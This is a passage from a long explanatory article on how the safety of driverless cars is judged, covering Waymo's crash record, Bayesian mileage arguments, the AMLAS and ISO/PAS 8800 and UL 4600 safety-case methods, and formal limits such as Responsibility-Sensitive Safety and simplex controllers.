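Robotaxis also drive some miles without passengers, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to everyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by about 82%, as injury crashes did, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

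### Independent analyses and critics

The most substantial outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Its researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 in which automation was engaged, and judged which ones a driver would normally report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 22% met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles of driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same places and years was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own result.

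The study also supports the suspicion about rear-end crashes. IIHS's *Rise of the machines* found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

The results are less consistent across cities. In the IIHS study, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly above the human rate, though the sample was small. In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, the largest reduction among the three original cities was in San Francisco, at 90%. The two analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure for San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies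 in which crashes count as reportable to the police. Injury counts seem more reliable here, since people judge more consistently whether someone was hurt than whether to report a dent to the police.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study which found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. However, the reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't independent of the company.

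Critics have asked for more evaluations that do not involve Waymo. Quartz, summarising the *Los Angeles Times*, also lists the small number of severe crashes and the cars' restriction to city roads mapped in advance. Waymo replies that its crash data come from federally required reports, that anyone can download the crash and mileage data and repeat the calculation, and that its methods have passed peer review. IIHS chose its own method and crash measure, which answers part of the criticism, but it also relied on mileage data available only from Waymo.

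Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, such as by counting only crashes in which their car was mostly at fault, or by comparing easy driving with an average that includes hard driving. Waymo's published comparison avoids both, since it counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts for location. Koopman also objects that a low average can hide particular dangers and careless behaviour. A car that illegally passes stopped school buses, as Waymo's did before a recall, may pass many of them before it hits a child and the crash rate changes.

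### What a clean record adds to earlier confidence

The mileage rule assumes that we know nothing about a car except how far it has driven. Engineers have other reasons to trust a car before it goes on the road, and a Bayesian calculation shows how much the miles add to those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* about systems such as flight controls, which were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

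They first considered an observer with no prior knowledge. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀ the chance is one half, so a fleet that has driven 100 million miles with no deaths has only an even chance of driving another 100 million without one. Likewise, for an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion. Prior belief can shorten the wait, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one of their examples, testers who need a median time to failure of a million hours, but can run the system for only a thousand, must believe in the million almost completely before the test begins.

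Road vehicles are an easier case than aircraft because the human standard is lower. That standard, one death in 92 million miles, is about one in 3.7 million hours at 25 miles per hour, roughly 270 times the rate the aviation limit allows. Waymo's fleet drove more than 92 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later review of their own argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what can be shown, which depends on the system and the available evidence.

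The prior is the weak point of a Bayesian calculation, because a full prior assigns a probability to every possible death rate and hardly anyone can justify all those numbers. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) instead ask an assessor to state only their confidence that the car has met its engineering goal, such as being 100 times safer than a human driver. Their method, called conservative Bayesian inference, then uses whichever prior fits this statement and gives the least favourable conclusion.

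With no deaths so far, the least favourable prior allows only two possibilities, that the car exactly meets its goal or that its death rate is just above the human rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets its goal has odds of 9 to 1. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, they need odds of 19 to 1. The odds must rise by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which must rise by a factor of 171, and that takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

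By the same formula, a single death raises the optimistic assessor's requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. The increase is this large because the method has to allow for the possibility that a car which met its goal would almost never kill anyone, in which case a death is strong evidence that this car did not meet it. This caution has a serious drawback, since even an excellent fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash, perhaps when another driver hits one of its cars. An assessor could reduce the requirement by justifying a less extreme lower limit on the death rate.

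All these calculations also assume that each mile is independent of the others. A fleet that runs identical software may break this assumption, because a flaw that appears in fog can affect every car in the city on the same morning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to assessors who doubt that the miles are independent. The level of detail in the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* finds that logs which count a monitor's failures without separating missed hazards from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

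### New software and new streets

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. Koopman argues that every update, and every change in where the cars drive, potentially invalidates earlier experience. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs, arguing that a fix can make a system worse by any amount and that only a long period of operation afterwards shows that it has not.

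Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how far a new version must drive without a death to earn the same 95% confidence as the old version, which has driven its 69 million miles without one. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it has to drive about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million the old version needed because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version had met its goal, and has no such direct confidence in the new one. More miles with the old version can't rule out the possibility that it was extremely safe and the new one isn't. The same figures apply to a move from one city to another.

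Even a mild change considerably reduces the value of old evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered an invented example in which the season changes from winter to summer but the software stays the same, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure provided as much evidence as about 120 summer ones.

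Waymo defends pooling by arguing that smaller samples have less statistical power, that recent miles dominate the total, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking commonly combine several manufacturers' systems. It is right about the recent miles, since the total was 170.7 million in December 2025 and more than a third of all the driving took place in the following six months, at almost four million miles a week.

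At that pace, pooling is a bigger problem for some outcomes than for others. If the whole fleet ran one version for four weeks, it would cover about 15 million miles. It would have about 58 injury crashes at the human benchmark rate and about 10 at Waymo's average rate, a difference large enough to detect easily. At the benchmark rate it would also have about three serious crashes, so four weeks with none would be just enough to support a claim for that version. For deaths, at the 2013 national rate, one version would have to stay in service for about 16 months. A company that updates its software every few weeks can therefore check each version's injury rate but cannot check its death rate.

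A bad version would not show up in the pooled figure. Suppose Waymo had released software that was only as safe as a human driver and withdrawn it after a week. That release would have added about 12 injury crashes to the total of 183 and lowered the overall reduction from 82% to 81%. Waymo answers that its published record measures the effect of the service as a whole and that it tests each new version against separate acceptance criteria before release.

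Waymo also excludes freeways, because it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. It says it will report them separately once it has enough. Until then, the record supports no claim about how safely the cars merge at 65 miles per hour, however many miles they drive on city streets.

### A record comes only after deployment

The most serious limit is that a company can build up a driverless record only by first exposing the public to the car. Strigini compares the problem to certifying airliners. Most large airliners have turned out to be safe, but regulators certifying a new type have to decide whether it will be as safe as the others or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before anyone corrects the design. Waymo accepts this limit. It describes its crash statistics as a check made after deployment and says its claim to be "safe enough" rests on a safety case completed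 before release.

Gradual deployment reduces the difficulty but does not remove it. The operational-data study describes work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small fleet and uses each period of safe driving to justify a limited further period. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, for an observer who knows only the driving record, the next stage has a 95% chance of passing without a failure if it is about one nineteenth as long as the record so far. Faster growth needs some other reason for confidence.

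For most companies, the driving record supports very few conclusions about safety. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but could not calculate crash rates because it had no mileage for either company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA. This method can show, for example, that intersection crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, but not whether a fleet is safe, because a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

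Even a company that publishes its mileage needs many miles to show that its cars are safe. A million miles without an injury crash would support the claim that the true rate is below 3.0 per million, slightly better than Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. But those miles would provide almost no evidence about serious injuries, since human drivers average one serious-injury crash in nearly five million miles.

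Testers can identify a very unsafe system without a road record. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

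## The case for a safety argument built up from each learned component

A company launching its first driverless car has no driving record to show that the car is safe. Safety engineers at the University of York and elsewhere hold that the company must argue for the car's safety before it drives on public roads, and that the argument must cover each learned component. For each one, the developer works out how an error could hurt someone, sets requirements that keep the risk tolerable, and gathers evidence that the component meets them. Rules for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety arguments backed by evidence, known as safety cases.

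This approach can protect people who are too few to affect a crash rate. If wheelchair users make up one pedestrian in a thousand, a fleet that never recognised them could still have a good overall record. A developer can set a detection requirement for wheelchair users and test it before deploying any cars. The argument also links each hazard to a particular piece of software. An engineer tracing how Uber's car might hit someone crossing the road would have had reason to check what happened to the predicted path whenever the software reclassified the person.

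### From a missed stop sign to a detection rate

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes York's method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages cover the component's role in the car, requirements, data, training, verification and integration into the vehicle. Developers return to an earlier stage when the results of a later one are bad. The paper's running example is a camera-based detector for stop signs.

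The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. The developers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles they can accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide that number by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera supplies many frames of each sign, so they also work out how many of those frames the detector has to get right, and from how far away, for the car to stop comfortably. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

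They don't show the arithmetic behind the 95%, but invented figures can illustrate it. Suppose the developers tolerate one missed sign per 1,000 miles and the car passes 500 signs in that distance, so it can miss at most 0.2% of them. At 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes gently needs about 45 metres to stop. It covers the 35 metres between the 80-metre mark and the start of braking in 2.6 seconds, which gives the detector 26 frames at ten frames a second. If the planner needs ten detections to accept a sign, and misses are independent, a detector that is right in 95% of frames will almost never give it too few.

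As with pedestrians, the result is very different if the misses are concentrated on a few objects. A detector that never finds 5% of signs, perhaps because they are faded, misses 25 of the 500. The developers allowed only one miss, so the detection rate would have to be 99.8%. The requirement could still be read as allowing this detector, because "any stop sign" could mean that the detector must reach 95% on each sign or only across all frames together.

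The detector must also have less than a 1% chance per frame of reporting a stop sign where none exists, and it must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. At ten frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% produces a false sign every ten seconds on average, which is acceptable only if later software ignores detections that quickly disappear.

AMLAS supplies an argument template for each stage, a diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system. The first template starts with the claim that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. It attaches descriptions of the car and its surroundings to this claim, along with the assumption that the engineers identified the right requirements when they analysed the whole vehicle's hazards. The claim then divides into smaller claims until each one is supported by a piece of evidence, such as a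 test report. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can follow the branches down to the weakest piece of evidence.

### When the score differs from the intention

In the second stage, the developers translate the safety requirements into a score that machine-learning engineers can measure. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, which combines the share of real signs found, the share of reported signs that are real, and how closely the detector's boxes overlap the true ones. They require a score of at least 0.90.

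This translation can lose the original requirement. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames, with accurate boxes and no false alarms, scores about 0.90. It passes the test but fails the 95% safety requirement the test was supposed to represent. Paterson and colleagues do say that developers must show that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements. Here they would have to raise the threshold or, more simply, measure the detection rate separately.

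The requirements may also leave out other parts of the intention. People who ask for a car that obeys stop signs want it to enter junctions safely. A human driver who sees a line painted across the road and a bare post beside it may guess that someone has knocked the sign down. A detector can meet its full specification and still not help here, because there is no sign to detect. Paterson and colleagues regard this as the biggest challenge in replacing human decisions with a learned component, since developers have to state what human drivers leave implicit.

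They offer two ways to check the translation. Experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a car whose detector only just meets them and see whether it drives safely. The simulation would expose the problem with the 95% figure if the testers made the detector miss the same signs repeatedly. If they scattered the misses at random, the car would stop at every junction and the requirement would look sound.

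### Data, training and verification

The detector also has to keep its score of 0.90 in bad conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden. These make 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), and the developers have to collect images of every combination that can occur. With 100 images for each, that could mean nearly 173,000 images of stop signs. Another condition with four levels would quadruple that total.

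Paterson and colleagues set four kinds of requirement for the data:

- **Relevance:** the images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs used on British roads.
- **Accuracy:** the people labelling the images must draw each box around the whole sign, including any hidden part.
- **Balance:** each sign in the highway code must appear equally often.
- **Completeness:** the images must cover the combinations of conditions.

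Real datasets rarely meet such requirements exactly. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that British roads don't have. The images were also taken with a different camera, which the developers argue performs comparably. There are too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. The developers record each decision and its justification in the safety case, so a reviewer can challenge specific points, such as whether a neural network responds to synthetic rain as it would to real rain.

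Nobody can prove that the list of conditions is complete. The example has no entry for falling snow, so a dataset could cover all 1,728 combinations without including a snowy image. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a complete set of inputs is impossible for a camera on open roads. Developers can exclude a condition such as snow from the operational design domain only if someone has thought of it.

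During training, the developers produce many candidate detectors and record why they chose one. If several meet the safety requirements, the developers weigh missed signs against false detections. A separate team should then verify the chosen detector on images that its developers have never used. These images deliberately over-represent hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. The verification team can also add artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90, then compare that level of fog with what is expected in service. The comparison is valid only if the team can relate the artificial fog to real visibility.

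For some networks, engineers can prove mathematically that no sufficiently small change to a given image will alter the output. Paterson and colleagues report that these proofs do not yet scale to many networks that industry uses. Each proof also applies only to one image and small changes to it, so a proof about one photograph of a stop sign covers very little of what the car will see.

In the final stage, developers put the detector into the car. The car's small computer may need a compressed version of the network that stores its weights less precisely, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that hardware. They also list the assumptions on which the results depend and plan how to detect when one stops being true. A runtime monitor can check the detector's performance during driving and switch the car to another mode. Staff can also review whether the requirements still make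 sense. When an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer went into clinical use under AMLAS, for example, its users found a hazard the original analysis had missed. The tool could identify cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue.

An independent team has applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system tested in simulation, and a team including one of the method's authors has applied it to a wildfire alarm. These studies show that engineers can carry out the method but do not show that it prevents crashes. Paterson and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to define precise safety metrics and justify the data requirements. The method mainly covers perception and prediction components trained on labelled examples, so a learned planner may need a different approach.

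### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

The car industry now has its own guidance for such arguments. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and SOTIF to learned components. It covers how to derive their requirements, manage their datasets, test them, monitor them in service and reapprove them after retraining. It also includes a model of how AI errors arise and an example of an assurance argument. According to Paterson and colleagues, AMLAS supported its development.

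The document does not specify what detection rate is good enough. ISO explains that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee a low risk. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building an argument for each project. It also leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level standards, so, like AMLAS, it depends on someone else having found the right hazards.

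The first edition of ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, is still current, although ISO lists it as due for revision. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for a full international standard in several parts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. A separate report, which DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* dates to June 2026, will work through examples.

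UL 4600 applies to the safety case for a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. UL published it in 2020, and the current third edition, from March 2023, added autonomous trucks. The standard gives developers long lists of matters that a safety case should address, but does not prescribe sensors, algorithms or a pass mark. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, gives examples such as mud covering a sensor or a pedestrian unexpectedly entering the road. For each such event, developers should explain how perception, prediction, braking and the other systems respond, what evidence supports this, and what risk remains.

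These lists pass on what other engineers have learned, which partly answers the objection that developers overlook hazards. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and UL expects design teams to add items to the lists for their own vehicle and domain.

UL 4600 also requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company. Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that this assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team make the detailed technical judgement. The assessor would notice a stop-sign requirement with no test report, but might not question whether 95% was the right figure.

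Developers can combine these documents. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) pairs UL 4600 with a newer ISO document on automated driving because the older car standards are insufficient for these systems. The global rules a UN forum adopted in June 2026 also rely on a safety case instead of a single performance figure, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

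### Adding up failure rates

Neither standard gives a formula for how often a component will fail in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose one. They start from a tolerable accident rate for the whole system and use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to calculate how often each component may fail. They then estimate the component's actual failure rate by dividing its possible inputs into small cells:

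λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the chance that the component gets a randomly chosen input wrong. Opᵢ is the share of inputs in use that fall into cell i, and λᵢ is the chance of an error on an input in that cell. The shares add up to one and form the operational profile.

In an invented example with three cells, the fault tree allows a pedestrian detector to be wrong on 0.5% of inputs. The developers estimate how often each kind of pedestrian appears, but the car enters service in a district with more nightlife than they expected.

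| Cell | Failure rate | Assumed share | Contribution | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in daylight | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 80% | 0.08% |
| Adult at night | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 15% | 0.15% |
| Person half hidden at night | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 5% | 1.00% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.38% | 100% | 1.23% |

The detector has not changed, but its overall failure rate is more than three times the estimate and well above the limit. Moving a share d of the inputs from cell a to cell b changes the total by d(λ_b − λ_a), so misjudging how often each cell occurs matters most when the cells have very different failure rates. Moving one percentage point of the inputs from daylight adults to half-hidden people raises the total from 0.38% to about 0.58%, which is already above the limit.

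The failure rates of rare cells are also hard to measure. If the 20% came from 4 errors in 20 test images, the 95% interval for that cell runs from about 6% to 44%. The total could then be anywhere from 0.24% to 0.62%, even if the assumed shares were exact.

Real cells are far smaller than these. Dong and colleagues make each one so small that every input in it should have the same correct label, then test random variations within the cell and count the errors. On an artificial dataset with two numbers per input, they used 62,500 cells and estimated a failure rate of 0.49% by weighting each cell by how common its inputs were. Counting every cell equally gave 0.30%, because the classifier's errors were concentrated where inputs were common. Camera images have too many possible cells to test them all, so the team tests a random sample and compresses each image into a few numbers to estimate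 how common it is.

The method treats the available data as a fair sample of the inputs the component will receive in use. This conflicts with good training practice, since AMLAS calls for equal numbers of each road sign, while real roads have many more speed limit signs than deer warnings. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest reweighting the data or estimating the profile from the vehicle's own recordings. These recordings don't need labels, so a large fleet can collect them cheaply and update the estimate when conditions change. For a first deployment in a new city, however, the developers have to predict the profile or send out cars with safety drivers to measure it.

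Cells with no labelled examples are harder to assess. Dong and colleagues assume the component is usually right and treat its majority answer within such a cell as correct. If a detector always mistakes people carrying large boxes for street furniture, the majority answer is "street furniture" and the estimated failure rate is zero. If these people make up 0.5% of pedestrians, the true total in the three-cell example is about 0.88%, not 0.38%. Dong and colleagues recognise that the assumption fails where a component performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label more of these inputs. They doubt any equally rigorous method can use weaker assumptions.

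The calculation can also help developers decide what to improve next, but the answer depends on the frequencies too. With the assumed shares in the three-cell example, halving the failure rate for half-hidden people lowers the total by 0.10 percentage points, barely more than the 0.09 points from eliminating every error in daylight. If half-hidden people made up less than about 0.9% of pedestrians, eliminating the daylight errors would lower the total more. With the actual shares, the reductions are 0.50 and 0.08 points, so reducing failures for half-hidden people is clearly the priority.

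### Looking for reasons to reject the argument

A safety case begins with the claim that the system is safe, and the people who write it usually want to release the product. They can easily collect tests that support the claim and never look for ones that would contradict it. A tidy diagram of the argument may make a weak case more persuasive, because it lists some document under each claim.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety argument templates for the UK's defence research laboratory. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, learned sensors, safety monitors and later changes to the system. Alongside the supporting evidence, the safety case lists "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might not hold. A defeater can be rebutting, which means it gives a reason to believe the claim is false, or undercutting, which means it gives a reason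 to doubt the claim without showing that it is false.

Suppose a developer claims that the stop-sign detector meets its 95% requirement because it found signs in 96% of the verification images. A log from a test drive in which the detector repeatedly missed faded signs would be a rebutting defeater. The developer would have to improve the detector, restrict where the car drives or show that the log was wrong. If the developer instead learned that many verification images came from the same junctions as the training images, that would be an undercutting defeater. The detector might still meet the requirement, but the developer would need new images to show it.

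To find defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend looking for missing hazards, personal bias and thin test coverage. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the claim is false. Trying to win an argument, rather than just checking documents, gives them a reason to look for missing tests. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where defence staff and outside experts from the US and Germany looked for defeaters in the templates.

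The method still depends on someone thinking of the right objection. Resolving 50 defeaters doesn't show how many others exist. Bloomfield and colleagues also say that how to calculate the loss of confidence from each defeater is a research topic. In many cases, reviewers judge whether the remaining doubts are significant, and two competent reviewers may disagree. Field reports can supply objections that nobody raised in advance, if the company has decided beforehand which observations would make it withdraw a claim.

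### Certificates and audits since 2025

Companies have begun to seek outside approval for this kind of work, mostly for their development processes. In August 2025, China's Geely became the first car maker with a certificate for its AI safety process under ISO/PAS 8800, according to SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025). A year later, TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate, for the management processes at the research centre of another Chinese car maker, Dongfeng. These certificates show that a company has a procedure for setting and checking requirements, but they don't cover the detection rate of any particular car.

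*Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (Cox, 2026) reports that the chip-design company Synopsys received the first ISO/PAS 8800 product certificate in May 2026. A supplier's certified part can support one branch of a car maker's safety argument, but the car maker still has to show that the part suits its vehicle and the roads where the vehicle will drive.

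The trucking firm Gatik, which operates driverless vehicles, bases its safety case on UL 4600. Waymo (2025) announced that the German certification company TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing its safety case programme and its remote assistance. EVmagz reports that the auditors found Waymo's safety framework consistent with an industry guide to assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. This is stronger evidence than a company's own description of its methods, because outsiders examined how Waymo builds and reviews its arguments. But an auditor can confirm that a programme follows both documents without testing the detector or recalculating the failure rates in the safety case.

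## The case for fixed safety limits around the learned components

A safety case for a learned detector needs a failure rate, which depends on conditions nobody can list in full. To avoid relying on that rate, some engineers add a small piece of conventional software that blocks any command that would take the car outside fixed limits, and they prove that this software works. The learned driver can then be as large and opaque as its developers like, because commands that would break the limits never reach the brakes or the steering.

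*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this approach as separating "capability" from "authority". The learned controller proposes an action, which takes effect only if it passes a safety check. Engineers can then make some safety claims about the vehicle without first showing that the learned controller is correct.

The checking software can have a written specification and readable code, so the methods of ISO 26262 apply to it. The proof also remains valid after retraining, because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the learned driver. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to car makers, makes the boldest claim of this kind. Its *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a self-driving car that applies the company's rules to any driving policy "will never cause an accident".

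### A following distance with a proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

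Each rule becomes a set of formulas. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

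Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. The rear car takes one second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

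The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works through time in steps. While the gap is longer than the minimum, the cars cannot touch. When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has one response time to react, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula already covers the worst case for that period, so the cars don't collide, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. The car calculates a separate limit for each road user and applies the strictest, so the software doesn't have to check every combination of movements.

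People outside Mobileye have checked this reasoning, and the rules are short enough that a reader with school physics can find a mistake in them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expressed the lengthwise rules in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proved that they prevent collisions, in a form that carries over to working code. Braun's *Minimum safe distance* (2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation, which an engineer at a parts supplier had noticed and posted on LinkedIn.

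The proof holds only if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B, so the choice of numbers matters. If the front car could stop instantly, the minimum distance in the example would rise to 81.5 metres. If the rear car responded in half a second and always braked at 8 m/s², it would fall to about 13 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values because they determine what a driver may assume about other drivers.

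RSS also cannot guarantee that a car will never crash, since a car boxed in on a busy highway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. It guarantees only that the car will not be to blame. Blame depends on which assumptions count as reasonable, especially about people the car cannot see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not step suddenly into its path, since otherwise it would have to crawl past every parked vehicle. Under that assumption, a crash like the one in Santa Monica, where a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, could happen without the car breaking any rule. A regulator could require a more cautious assumption near schools, and cars would then have to pass parked vehicles there more slowly.

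### What a perception error does to the proof

The formula uses the true distance and speeds, but the car has only its perception software's estimates of them. Suppose the software reports a gap of 56.5 metres when the real gap is 46.5, so the check passes. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does the least that the rule requires, the rear car still needs ten metres to stop when it hits the front car at √(2 × 4 × 10), or 8.9 m/s (about 20 miles per hour). An error in speed can be as dangerous. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s and the software reports 20, the true minimum distance is 67.4 metres, nearly 11 metres more than the software calculates.

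Such an error removes the guarantee but does not necessarily cause a crash. If the rear car kept its speed during the response time, it would need only 45 metres, so a gap of 46.5 metres would still be just enough. Cars can also usually brake harder than 4 m/s². These margins can absorb moderate errors in distance. An engineer who knew the error never exceeded ten metres could restore the guarantee by requiring a measured gap of 66.5 metres.

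A margin of this kind doesn't help when the software misses a car completely. There is no distance to compare with the minimum, so the rule lets the self-driving car keep its speed or accelerate. If the missed car is stationary and the software first detects it 40 metres ahead, a self-driving car that does the least the rule requires will hit it at about 18 m/s, or 41 miles per hour.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a sensing mistake can still make the car cause an accident. They propose combining three sensing subsystems based on different technologies and following the majority. They calculate that this would cut the testing needed from a billion hours to about 100,000 hours if the subsystems' errors are nearly independent. Other researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to perception.

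### Switching to a simpler controller

Most of this work builds on the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. In this design, a high-performance controller does the normal driving with no guarantee of safety. A simple safe controller can do much less, but engineers have verified it. A monitor chooses which of them is in control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can also return control to the high-performance controller once the vehicle is safe and stable again.

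The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. Engineers therefore calculate the set of positions and speeds from which recovery is certain, and the monitor keeps the car inside it. For example, the safe controller might brake when the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. If engineers can prove that it will brake at 4 m/s², it has to take over at least 50 metres away. If they can prove only 3 m/s², it has to take over at about 67 metres, so the car brakes earlier than necessary if its brakes can in fact do better.

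Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026) gave a mobile robot several verified controllers so that safety limits would restrict its learned controller less. The robot uses whichever verified controller leaves the learned one the most freedom in the current situation. This design kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and when its main controller had learned by imitation. An alternative is a safety filter, which recalculates unsafe commands as the vehicle moves, but Jäger and colleagues note that filters can cause chattering, in which the commands switch rapidly back and forth.

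The original simplex design protects against bad control. But if the monitor uses the same object list as the main controller, and a pedestrian is missing from that list, it will not switch to the backup controller. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector, which has no learned parts. The detector compares lidar returns from neighbouring laser beams and treats a shallow slope between them as road and a steep one as an obstacle. It does not classify obstacles, because avoiding a collision requires knowing only where they are. This removes the kind of error that made Uber's software lose Elaine Herzberg's path each time it reclassified her.

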